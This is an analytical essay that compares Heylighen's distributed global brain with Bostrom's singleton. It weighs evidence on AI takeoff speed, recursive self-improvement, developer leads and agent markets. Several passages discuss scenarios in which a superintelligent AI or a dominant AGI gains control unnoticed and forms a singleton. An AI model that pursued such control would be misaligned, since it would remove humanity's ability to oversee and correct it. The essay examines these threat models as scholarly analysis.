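# The Global Brain and Bostrom's Singleton: Is Distributed Intelligence an Alternative?

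## What a singleton is, what a global brain is, and whether they exclude each other

The global brain and the singleton are two ideas about a world that contains intelligence far beyond the human level. Theorists of the global brain, chief among them Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, expect such intelligence to emerge from the network of all people and machines, with nobody in command. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. An artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than every rival could establish such an order. Heylighen has offered the global brain as a more likely and more desirable prospect. The definitions of the two ideas overlap a good deal, even though they look like opposites.

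### Bostrom's singleton

Mathematicians call a set with exactly one member a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Supremacy is relative to whoever is within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it.

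Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Two of his other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values, together with everyone who held them, would count as an "agency" in Bostrom's sense. A moral code could also be a singleton if it enforced itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour each other. Once enough people follow it, and can detect and punish cheats, outsiders do better by joining, and the code spreads until everyone obeys it. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a universal habit of politeness would not qualify.

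A singleton therefore "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise stay almost invisible. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, which independent powers make worse by each acting in their own interest. The standard example is an arms race, in which two states may both prefer that neither arms, yet each arms because it cannot trust the other. An authority able to inspect and restrain both would remove that reason to arm. Bostrom does not claim that singletons are good, and he holds that if one went bad, the whole civilisation would too.

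The singleton hypothesis is Bostrom's conjecture that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considers it more likely true than not. His main evidence is a historical trend towards larger social units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance would help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. Extrapolating from a trend is weak evidence, and the hypothesis is plausible largely because it is so broad. It sets no deadline, and a republic, a tyrant, a machine or a shared morality would each make it true.

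### Heylighen's global brain

In 2000, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, Heylighen defined the global brain as the emerging intelligent network of all people on the planet, their computers and the communication links between them. "No person, organization or computer is in control of this system," he wrote. In a later summary, *The Global Brain*, he called the ability behind it "distributed intelligence", meaning problem-solving that emerges from the coordinated interactions of a great many people and computers, not from any single one.

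The idea of a global brain is older than the Internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traced it through Herbert Spencer's nineteenth-century account of society as an organism, the universal stores of knowledge that Paul Otlet and H. G. Wells imagined in the 1930s, and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's "noosphere", a planetary network of thought. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded a Global Brain Group in 1996, and CLEA, a research centre at Heylighen's university, later used a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation to create a Global Brain Institute.

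Heylighen borrows a model from neuroscience to explain how a network with nobody in charge could become more intelligent. In the brain, two neurons that fire in close succession strengthen their connection. In the web version, which he developed with Johan Bollen, two pages that the same user visits within a short interval get a stronger link, or a new one, and links that few people use eventually disappear. Users reorganise the network for everyone else by following their own interests, whether or not they intend to.

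Heylighen makes his largest promises in the essay *Return to Eden?* (2014), whose abstract appears in the P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*. He argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and artefacts rather than held in a single AI system. He gives this network four attributes of God, each in a "pragmatic" version. It will be omniscient, knowing everything needed to solve humanity's problems; omnipresent, available to anyone at any time; omnipotent, able to supply any product or service at negligible cost; and omnibenevolent, aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He thinks all this is likely within a few decades and compares the result to the Garden of Eden, a state of abundance and peace.

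Heylighen lists several dangers on the way to a global brain: cascading failures in an over-connected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the decay of human abilities through a passive way of life, and a conservative backlash against rapid change. The precautions he proposes include a "global immune system".

### Would a successful global brain be a singleton?

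Bostrom holds that every singleton can solve global coordination problems. A world at lasting peace, with its common problems solved, has also solved these coordination problems. This creates a dilemma for anyone who offers the global brain as an alternative. If the network reliably solves these problems, it looks like a singleton, but if it doesn't, arms races continue and the world doesn't reach lasting peace.

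Bostrom holds that every singleton can solve coordination problems, but it does not follow that anything that can solve them is a singleton. It must also have the two powers in his definition. A network that solves these problems "reliably" must largely have those powers. If it only shows governments how disarmament would suit them all, each can still rearm in secret. To end the arms race for good, some part of the network must be able to detect any government that breaks the agreement and stop it, however strong it is. An order that can do this to its strongest member can already defend its own supremacy, and it controls a major feature of its domain.

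Heylighen's own texts describe many of these mechanisms. In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, he wrote that the intelligent web only gives advice, but that the global community interacting through it can adopt rules, for instance on carbon dioxide, which people will have to obey as they obey national laws. He suggested a supranational regulator modelled on the World Wide Web Consortium, and he would tolerate outsiders only as long as they do not harm or endanger those inside. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) compared police, courts and armies to an immune system that deals with invaders and internal renegades. He concluded that the control system of world society "has both centralized and distributed components", with global institutions as the centralised part.

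Heylighen also doubts that rival global brains could last. He thinks the Cold War showed that a bloc that cuts itself off develops more slowly, falls further behind, and eventually has to open up. This fits Bostrom's definition less closely, because Bostrom requires an ability to prevent rivals, while Heylighen describes a tendency for rivals to fail. A bloc that is falling behind economically can still keep its nuclear weapons for decades. The World Wide Web Consortium is also a weak model, since it publishes standards and cannot coerce a state.

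Bostrom writes only that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" among many independent powers, which leaves a way out of the dilemma. If states could solve these problems through treaties that each remained free to leave, the world would have the benefits without the singleton. An advocate who argues this has to explain what would keep the treaties in force when one state could gain a great deal by leaving.

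Another reply is that a network without a commander is not an "agency", so it cannot be the single agency at the top. Heylighen partly supports this. He denies that the global brain is an autonomous entity and compares it to a market, where supply follows demand and nobody gives orders. But the shared values and self-enforcing code that Bostrom counts as possible singletons have no commander either, and Heylighen predicts something close to both. He foresees a global consensus about values and standards. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* he also relies on "conformist pressure", the tendency of a majority in close communication to impose its views on the minority. A free rider, who profits from others' cooperation without contributing, is usually a minority of one and gives way.

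A narrower version of the reply is stronger. Bostrom's examples without a ruler count as singletons because they produce coordinated behaviour towards a goal, which a market does not. Heylighen concedes that markets generate speculative bubbles and disregard pollution, and that only an outside system, a government, can steer them by imposing regulations, taxes or subsidies on all participants. So a global brain that works purely like a market is not a singleton, and for the same reason it does not solve the coordination problems. Adding a government may solve them, but then the global brain has an agency at the top. The predicted consensus on values does not change this much, because two states that both value safety can still arm against each other. Heylighen's list of universal values includes health, friendship, safety and freedom, but he leaves their practical implementation open to discussion.

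Because Bostrom's usage is broad enough to make both a worldwide moral consensus and a machine dictator singletons, proving that a global brain would be one tells people little about life under it. Critics of Bostrom tend to have the dictator in mind. Cadell Last, a global brain theorist whose 2016 paper is excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, charged him with offering control by centralised elite groups, "some form of Global State" that develops advanced technology in secret. Last was responding to a talk at the United Nations, and the charge fits few of the singletons in Bostrom's earlier note. Last also endorses Heylighen's view that growing connectivity requires global institutions, with rules and mechanisms to enforce them, and complains that he sees no such institutions. He seems to disagree with Bostrom mostly about who would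 hold power at the global level.

### A World of Views

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, come nearer to a real alternative to a singleton. They imagine humans, machines and mixed organisations grouping themselves by worldview (their values and ways of seeing) rather than by territory, as people do now. An agent can belong to several such groups and leave any of them easily, and nation states disappear. They base the case for this diversity on "antifragility", Nassim Taleb's word for the property of gaining from shocks. Their model is evolution, which involves a vast number of experiments that each use few resources. Most fail locally, but the rare success spreads and brings gains that outweigh the losses. In a hierarchy, a shock that disables the top can paralyse everything below. They therefore reject world government as "just another control layer" on top of existing hierarchies,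 and as infeasible in a world that changes so fast.

They place many worldviews at the highest level, which appears to rule out a singleton, but they also require a common platform that carries all exchange between groups and safeguards the conditions of abundance. They write that cooperation is always a matter of choice "beyond the necessary support in the global platform of sustainability". This exception is large, because if everyone must support the platform, someone has to deal with those who refuse or attack it. An agency able to do so would resemble Bostrom's nearly invisible machine, which enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves its inhabitants alone. Without such an agency, the platform lasts only as long as every group capable of wrecking it chooses not to.

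Veitas and Weinbaum warn that a single person of modest means could build a nuclear device or a lethal biological agent. They argue that once there is enough for everyone, aggressive competition will stop making economic or political sense. Abundance would remove one motive for attack but leave fear and fanaticism, and for those they count on a deep change in human psychology. They also admit that their vision does not promise every individual a safe or peaceful world. *A World of Views* therefore describes a very thin singleton if there is an enforcer behind the platform. Otherwise it describes a true alternative to a singleton, which keeps its independence by giving up the peace promised in *Return to Eden?*.

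### Distributed computation and distributed control

Since a global brain could also be a singleton, the remaining disagreement is about how a top level would arise and who would run it. Heylighen expects the links among people, firms and computers to grow denser gradually. Bostrom describes a route in which one agency makes a breakthrough that gives it a technological lead large enough to stop all rivals from catching up. But he also describes a slower route, close to Heylighen's, in which support for common institutions builds as coordination problems become more pressing. Both cite Robert Wright's *Nonzero* on the long-term trend toward larger and more cooperative societies.

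The speeds differ more sharply. In 2007 Heylighen expected most of the developments he predicted to happen within ten to twenty years, and thought that within half a century everyone would recognise the global superorganism, a world society so integrated that it functions as one organism. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months, would leave no time for institutions to develop around it.

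Heylighen wants the global brain to serve humanity's values, but his texts imply several ways of adding them up, and these can conflict. A market weighs people by what they can pay, and conformist pressure favours the majority. Achieving the greatest happiness for the greatest number may require overriding both. Whose values count in a singleton depends on its type: they could be those of a republic's voters, a dictator, or whoever shaped a machine's goals.

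The word "distributed" can describe either computation or control. Distributed computation means that many parts do the intelligent work, whoever commands them, while distributed control means that many independent parties hold the power to set goals and stop actions. Heylighen's definition includes both, but the first can exist without the second. In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, he noted that one could make the whole web learn by building a huge central database that records the browsing of millions of users. The users would supply the knowledge, but the database's owner would decide what to do with it. He thought this would be only a short-term solution, because it fitted the idea of a global brain so poorly. Fourteen years later, Veitas and Weinbaum wrote that the Internet had begun with roughly equal nodes, but that a few huge hubs, such as Facebook, Google and Amazon, now controlled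 most of its information and traffic.

| | One agency holds control | Many independent parties hold control |
|---|---|---|
| **One system does the intelligent work** | A superintelligent machine that nobody can challenge | A powerful machine that acts only when several states agree |
| **Many parts do the intelligent work** | A world dictatorship that runs on networked computers; a global brain under a regulator that can overrule everyone | A World of Views whose platform has no enforcer |

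Everything in the left-hand column is a singleton, however many computers and people take part in the thinking. In the right-hand column, if the parties all hold the same goals and act on them together, Bostrom would count them as one agency, and so as a singleton. If they disagree and each can act on the disagreement, there is no singleton, and they have to bargain whenever they need to coordinate.

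## Theory and forecasts: will superhuman intelligence arise in a network or in one system?

Whether the world ends up with one top agency or many depends partly on where superhuman intelligence appears first. If one system reaches it well before everything else, the system or its owner could take control of the rest. No one has that chance if ability rises across the whole network together. Heylighen leans toward the network and Bostrom toward a single system, and there is now some evidence on the assumptions behind each view.

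### The case for a single system

The usual argument for a single system starts from self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves. It will be better than they are at many tasks, including designing intelligent machines, so it can design a successor that they could not have designed. That successor can do the same, and so on. The chain can go far only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design the next machine. The argument does not need an exact measure of intelligence. Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, credits Chalmers with showing that it needs only some key abilities that can keep rising.

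Bostrom's book, published in 2014, expresses the speed of this process as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so it is high when improvements are hard to find. People supply all the effort at first, but once the system does most of the work on itself, optimization power grows along with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If it rises faster than that, growth slows.

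In a more dramatic version, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Goertzel quotes a 1996 essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so within four years the speed would grow without limit. Yudkowsky's figures implied that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in 2021, and he has since repudiated parts of the essay. The arithmetic leaves out work that faster thinking does not speed up, such as building a chip factory.

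Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff lasting "minutes, hours or days", which is shorter than the days to months that people often mean by the term. In such a case, he says, "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost." Goertzel objects that Bostrom's wording shows he is assuming a bad outcome, when the new intelligence might help humanity or ignore it. Goertzel mostly agrees with Bostrom on timing. Both expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI within years, and Goertzel thinks it will take well under the sixteen years that the futurist Ray Kurzweil allows.

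The speed of a takeoff matters because a lead that hardly matters in a slow takeoff could be decisive in a fast one. If two developers improve at the same rate, with one three months behind, and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every week, thirteen doublings fit into the gap, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable.

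### Does intelligence need a body?

Heylighen replied to Chalmers in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argued that intelligence needs a body in the world, that self-improvement has diminishing returns, and that every advance that helps one AI also helps the network, so the AI never catches up with the network.

He had explained the point about bodies a year earlier, when Goertzel interviewed him for H+ Magazine. Real intelligence, he said, emerges only when a system constantly interacts with a complex and changing environment. The more information flows between the system and its environment, the more problems the system can solve. The widest channel he could see was the whole human population with its smartphones, plus the sensors and machines around them. He also thought that an AI would solve few real-life problems without the data people had put on the Internet. He suspected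 that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, owed most of its success to text written by people. Goertzel answered that Watson only looked things up. He said a true artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most kinds of task, would use what it read in its own thinking and reach ideas that were in none of its sources.

Goertzel's expectation has held up well in mathematics, where AI systems have produced new results without a human-like body. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much time computers need to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32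 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

But mathematics is the field where a body should matter least. An AI can use a proof-checking program to find out at once whether an argument works, so the environment it has to interact with fits inside a computer. Success in mathematics is less informative about running a hospital or winning a war.

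Heylighen's point about data has also held up better than his point about bodies. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes large language models, the kind of AI behind most current systems, as products of "the accumulated output of human social cognition". The global network did supply the training data. But a developer can copy that data and train on it in private, and the people who wrote it get no say in what the model does afterwards.

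### Does self-improvement run out?

Heylighen uses the example of a compiler to show how self-improvement could stall. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. A good compiler also makes the translated program more efficient, and it can do this to its own code. In Heylighen's illustration, the first pass makes the compiler twice as fast, the second makes it 1.3 times faster again, and the third 1.1 times. The total speedup is 2 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 2.86, and after that there is almost nothing left to gain. If every pass gave a speedup of 1.3 instead, ten passes would multiply the speed by 13.8, and the next ten would multiply it by 13.8 again.

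Heylighen chose the falling numbers in this example himself, so it shows what diminishing returns would do but gives no reason to expect them. Returns can also keep shrinking without putting a ceiling on speed. Suppose the first pass adds 100% to the speed, the second 50%, the third 33%, and so on. The total speedup is 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × …, which reaches 11 after ten passes and 101 after a hundred. If a faster system also finishes each pass sooner, its speed grows roughly exponentially over time, even though each pass adds a smaller percentage. A compiler is also a pessimistic model because a faster compiler still applies the same techniques, while an AI that does research may discover new ones.

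In the H+ Magazine interview, Heylighen predicted that growth would follow an S-shaped curve, nearly exponential at first, then constant, before coming to a provisional halt. He thought the constant phase might have begun around 2000, because people already felt too overwhelmed by change to adapt and innovate as well as before. He still expected spectacular inventions, but not at an ever-increasing speed. He called this a subjective impression. His record on particular technologies is mixed. By his own account, in 1996 he had foreseen recommendation systems and something like the smartphone, but he missed wikis and expected too much of machine reasoning over labelled web pages.

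METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It studied performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

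The estimate is rough. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

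By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

Under Bostrom's ratio, that steady rate has two possible explanations. AI may have added little to the research effort because writing code was never what slowed it down. Or AI may have added a good deal while the remaining problems became harder at the same rate, as Heylighen would expect. Google's result is also a company's assessment of itself, and such assessments can be too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's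 July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

At least at one leading developer, the evidence on balance counts against Heylighen's forecast that innovation would stop accelerating. It does not settle his argument about returns, because a single doubling of the pace fits both compiler series, including the one that later stalls. A doubling is also not a fast takeoff, since progress that used to take two years would still take one year.

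### Can one developer get far enough ahead?

Heylighen argues that better chips and algorithms improve the whole network as well as any single AI, so the network keeps advancing while an AI tries to catch up. On one reading this is true by definition, because the global brain includes every AI and no AI can outperform a whole that contains it. But that doesn't protect anyone from an AI that gains control. Protection depends on whether everyone else can keep up with the leading AI, and so on how quickly its advances reach them.

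In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), an exchange about Heylighen's vision of a benevolent global brain, Goertzel grants that the vision is plausible but sees no strong argument that it is likely. He says individual AGI systems might "become super-intelligent and dominant" before such a network has a chance to flourish.

His own view combines the two pictures. He told Heylighen in the H+ Magazine interview that someone would probably build a human-level AGI on a fairly small network of computers within a few decades, and that this AGI would then join the global brain and make it far more intelligent. Later, AGIs would dominate the network, and some would use its human part as an incubator and then leave it behind. Heylighen thought it hardly mattered where such a system ran, since it would draw on the whole Internet. But a system that runs on one organisation's computers has an owner who can switch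 it off, copy it or keep others from using it.

By 2015 Goertzel sounded closer to Heylighen. In his review of Bostrom, he concluded that AGI is emerging through the loosely coordinated efforts of a huge network of people and institutions. He wanted open-source development, which he thought would lead to several AGIs that balance one another and coordinate. He admitted that bad actors could copy the code, but guessed that they would move more slowly than everyone else. This is all consistent with his earlier view, because a network can build an AI that later dominates it.

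In the same review, Goertzel defends an "AGI Nanny", a temporary system that would police dangerous technologies while more advanced AI develops at a measured pace. He concedes that it would be a kind of police state, and he thinks it might arise half-spontaneously from AI-powered monitoring across the Internet. If it arose that way and nobody could resist it, it would be a singleton that had grown out of the network.

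Goertzel also expected large companies to lead AI development, ahead of any secret project under the United Nations, and they have. These companies do not share every advance with the network. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but found it unclear how much better it was at discovering flaws in practice. Two months after the restricted release, Anthropic gave the general public a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

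Rivals have nevertheless stayed close. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, Google's new model scored 53 on an index of general ability at the end of September 2026, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. So a company can gain a lot on its rivals in well under a year. However, the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and Google had so far opened its new model only to selected users.

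At the current pace, a lead of a few months does not look decisive. Higher test scores do not give the leader the means to disarm a rival, and a nuclear state could respond to a threat long before the leader's capability had doubled many times. If capability began to double every week, the same lead could be decisive. Heylighen's argument about the gap therefore holds only if takeoff is slowed by diminishing returns, as he argues, or by something else.

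### Collectives of AI agents

More recently, Evans and colleagues have argued for the network on the grounds that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, and language let each generation build on what the last one knew. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

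Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside single models. In a study they cite, models trained to reason step by step, including DeepSeek-R1, produced something like a debate in which different perspectives question and correct one another, although nobody had trained them to do this. When the researchers strengthened this internal conversation, accuracy on hard tasks rose. Evans and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single superhuman mind is "almost certainly wrong" and leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

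The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a single developer can own the whole debate. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results. Such an AI can gain the benefits of a society without relying on an outside one.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents can organise themselves without a manager. The agents bid in a market for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and whoever acts when a reward arrives collects the reward. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor then bids 3, and the executor's step earns a reward of 5. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, so it gains 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 5, so it gains 2. The planner profits without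 solving the task because it left the work in a state that another agent would pay for.

Every agent pays rent between tasks. Agents that run out of money disappear, and the system replaces them with altered versions. Rich agents produce variants of themselves. A newcomer automatically outbids its competitors the first time it is eligible to act, so it gets at least one trial.

The table compares the market's average results with those of single agents that had access to the full task. For the last two tasks, lower numbers are better.

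| Task | Market of agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics, % correct | 43.9 | 51.9 |
| Financial research, % correct | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Scientific research questions, % correct | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Chip design, energy multiplied by delay | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Moving data between clouds, cost | 673 | 930 |

The paper's headline figure for mathematics, 57.0%, comes from the best run. On average, the market did worse than the single agent in mathematics, although each of its members could write only short answers. It did better on the other four tasks. In financial research, the auctions contributed less than the replacement of failed agents with new kinds. The average was still 48.0% without auctions, but it fell to 26.0% without replacement.

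Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist could take over the market. They added an agent with access to every tool in the financial task, while each specialist had only one. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy as the specialists spread. This is encouraging for Heylighen, but it tests a narrow kind of dominance. All the agents ran on the same unchanging language model and differed only in their instructions and tools, so the generalist had more tools but was no more intelligent. The experimenters also set the rewards and the rent, which no agent could alter, so they kept control of the market in *Economy of Minds* even though the work was distributed.

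*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability, treats collectives of agents as a plausible route, whether they operate as a market or under central direction. It leaves open how much a group gains when all its members are copies of one model.

Central direction already works on a large scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes dozens of agents that wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. One researcher directed them, and one company owned the model they ran on. A developer with a decisive lead could similarly build a singleton from many cooperating agents under its control.

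## Evidence from biology: is world society like an organism?

Even if superhuman intelligence arises across the whole network, people need a reason to expect it to work for their benefit. The comparison with an organism seems to give one. A brain serves its body because the two live or die together. If humanity is becoming one organism and the network is its brain, the network should serve humanity without anyone taking command.

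Heylighen developed this comparison most fully in *The Global Superorganism*. He argues that treating society as if it were an organism makes sense of how it is changing. He does not claim that society is a superorganism in the strict sense, as an ant nest is. He thinks humanity is closer to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone as well as together.

### How Heylighen builds the superorganism

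Heylighen starts from the division of labour. Each specialist depends on others for supplies and must offer something that others will pay for. A firm with poor products loses its customers, and even a monopoly faces pressure to improve. As every part adjusts to the parts it deals with, the whole network becomes more efficient and more tightly connected, "without need for external selection". New specialists make use of others' waste, such as a firm that extracts medicines from the grape seeds left over from winemaking.

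The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life by "autopoiesis", or self-production, meaning that a living system makes its own components. Global society fits this definition because people and their tools produce more people and tools. Energy and materials flow in and waste flows out, but every component comes from other components of the same system. A country doesn't meet the definition because it imports people, goods and knowledge, so Heylighen applies it only to global society. He does not require society to reproduce, since a person without children is still alive. He also does not require it to grow its own skin, since the atmosphere can serve that purpose, as a borrowed shell does for a hermit crab.

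He then looks for organs in society, using a list of functions from the systems theorist James Grier Miller. Mines and farms take in raw materials, refineries digest them, roads and pipelines circulate them, and sewers excrete the waste. In the nervous system, reporters and scientists are the senses, libraries are the memory, and governments, markets and voters make the decisions.

The last step is to explain how such a body could pursue a goal with nobody in charge. An organism keeps certain quantities near a preferred level, as the human body does with its temperature. In a market, a shortage raises the price, the higher price draws in producers, and the extra supply brings the price down again. Heylighen therefore calls the market a distributed control system, whose target is what consumers collectively demand.

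These are real features of the world economy, but they do not show that the system benefits its members, because closure explains only how a system maintains itself. A world empire built on slavery could also produce all its own components, including mines, roads, archives and a slave market.

### The biologists' criterion

Evolutionary biologists have a stricter test. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen asked when natural selection justifies treating a group as an agent with its own purpose, leaving as many offspring as possible. They compared the mathematics of selection, which describes how gene frequencies change, with the mathematics of an agent choosing its best strategy, and looked for six links between the two. One link is that if every group already does as well as it can, no gene should become more or less common. Another is that if no gene is changing in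 frequency and no new variant could spread, every group must be doing as well as it can.

All six links hold when the members of each group are genetically identical. Four hold when members differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring. A better kind of group may then be possible, but a rare gene may fail to spread because its carriers do not end up together in the right combination. None of the links holds when members differ genetically and also compete to reproduce.

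No real species meets these conditions perfectly, and Gardner and Grafen accept the idea of a superorganism where selection within the group is negligible. Honeybee colonies come close, because workers destroy most of the eggs that other workers lay. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) extended the theory to colonies with one fertile queen and sterile workers. All six links hold there too, whether the queen, the workers or both determine the colony's traits. If the workers influence these traits, they must be at least slightly related to the queen, or selection cannot act on their contribution. All six links fail once workers or extra queens reproduce. Colonies with one fertile queen and sterile workers are rare even among social insects, and biologists have described them only in some stingless bees and ants.

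Human societies fall far short of this standard, and Heylighen agrees. He and Donald Campbell argued in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995) that because cooperators continue to compete with one another, people are ambivalent about society and large societies are weakly integrated. An extract in Principia Cybernetica's *Human society* (1995) contrasts people with the sterile castes of insects and describes a "continuous conflict" between what is best for an organisation and what is best for the individuals in it.

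### Why rival groups matter

A small example shows how competition between groups can favour cooperation, and what happens without that competition. Suppose each individual leaves 1 + *p* offspring, where *p* is the share of cooperators in its group, except that cooperators leave 0.2 fewer. Offspring inherit their parents' tendency to cooperate or not.

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators' offspring | Free riders' offspring | Cooperators after |
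|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 80 of 100 | 80 × 1.6 = 128 | 20 × 1.8 = 36 | 78.0% |
| Mostly selfish group | 20 of 100 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | 17.2% |
| Both groups together | 100 of 200 | 148 | 132 | 52.9% |
| One group with no rival | 50 of 100 | 50 × 1.3 = 65 | 50 × 1.5 = 75 | 46.4% |

The share of cooperators falls inside each of the two groups, but their overall share rises from 50% to 52.9% because the cooperative group grows faster. An equation by the geneticist George Price, which Gardner and Grafen use, separates the two effects. Selection between the groups adds just over 5.1 percentage points to the overall share, and selection inside them subtracts just under 2.3. A single group has no other group to outgrow, so the between-group effect is zero and only the loss remains. Even with two groups, the gain is temporary if they never mix or split, because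 the cooperative group eventually makes up nearly the whole population while its own share of cooperators keeps falling.

Biologists disagree about how much competition between groups it takes to make a superorganism. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson counts a response to selection between groups as group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen do not if selection continues within the groups, so they would not call either group in the example a superorganism. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines their conditions and distinguishes two ways of understanding the links between selection and optimization. A planet-wide society is not a superorganism on any of these views, because it has no rivals. Even if it suppresses all competition among its members, selection between groups cannot make it serve them.

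This weakens one of Heylighen's reassurances. He accepts that diseases and financial panics spread faster in a tightly connected world, but expects the danger to create selective pressure for new defences. He compares this to the circulation of the blood, which helped microbes to travel until white blood cells evolved to stop them. But those defences evolved because better-protected animals survived while animals without them died, and there is only one world society, so this kind of selection cannot act on it.

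### Can a single society adapt without rivals?

Heylighen and Wilson (2021), in *Glimpsing the Global Brain*, debated whether a system can adapt as a whole when selection doesn't act on it as a whole. Heylighen thought it could, through self-organisation. Each agent adjusts by trial and error until it no longer conflicts with its neighbours. Those neighbours adjust to their own neighbours in the same way, which spreads the adjustment through the system. Termites build large mounds by dropping mud where they smell earlier mud, and Wikipedia's editors improve text that strangers have left. He also pointed to science, which scientists coordinate worldwide while few other people notice.

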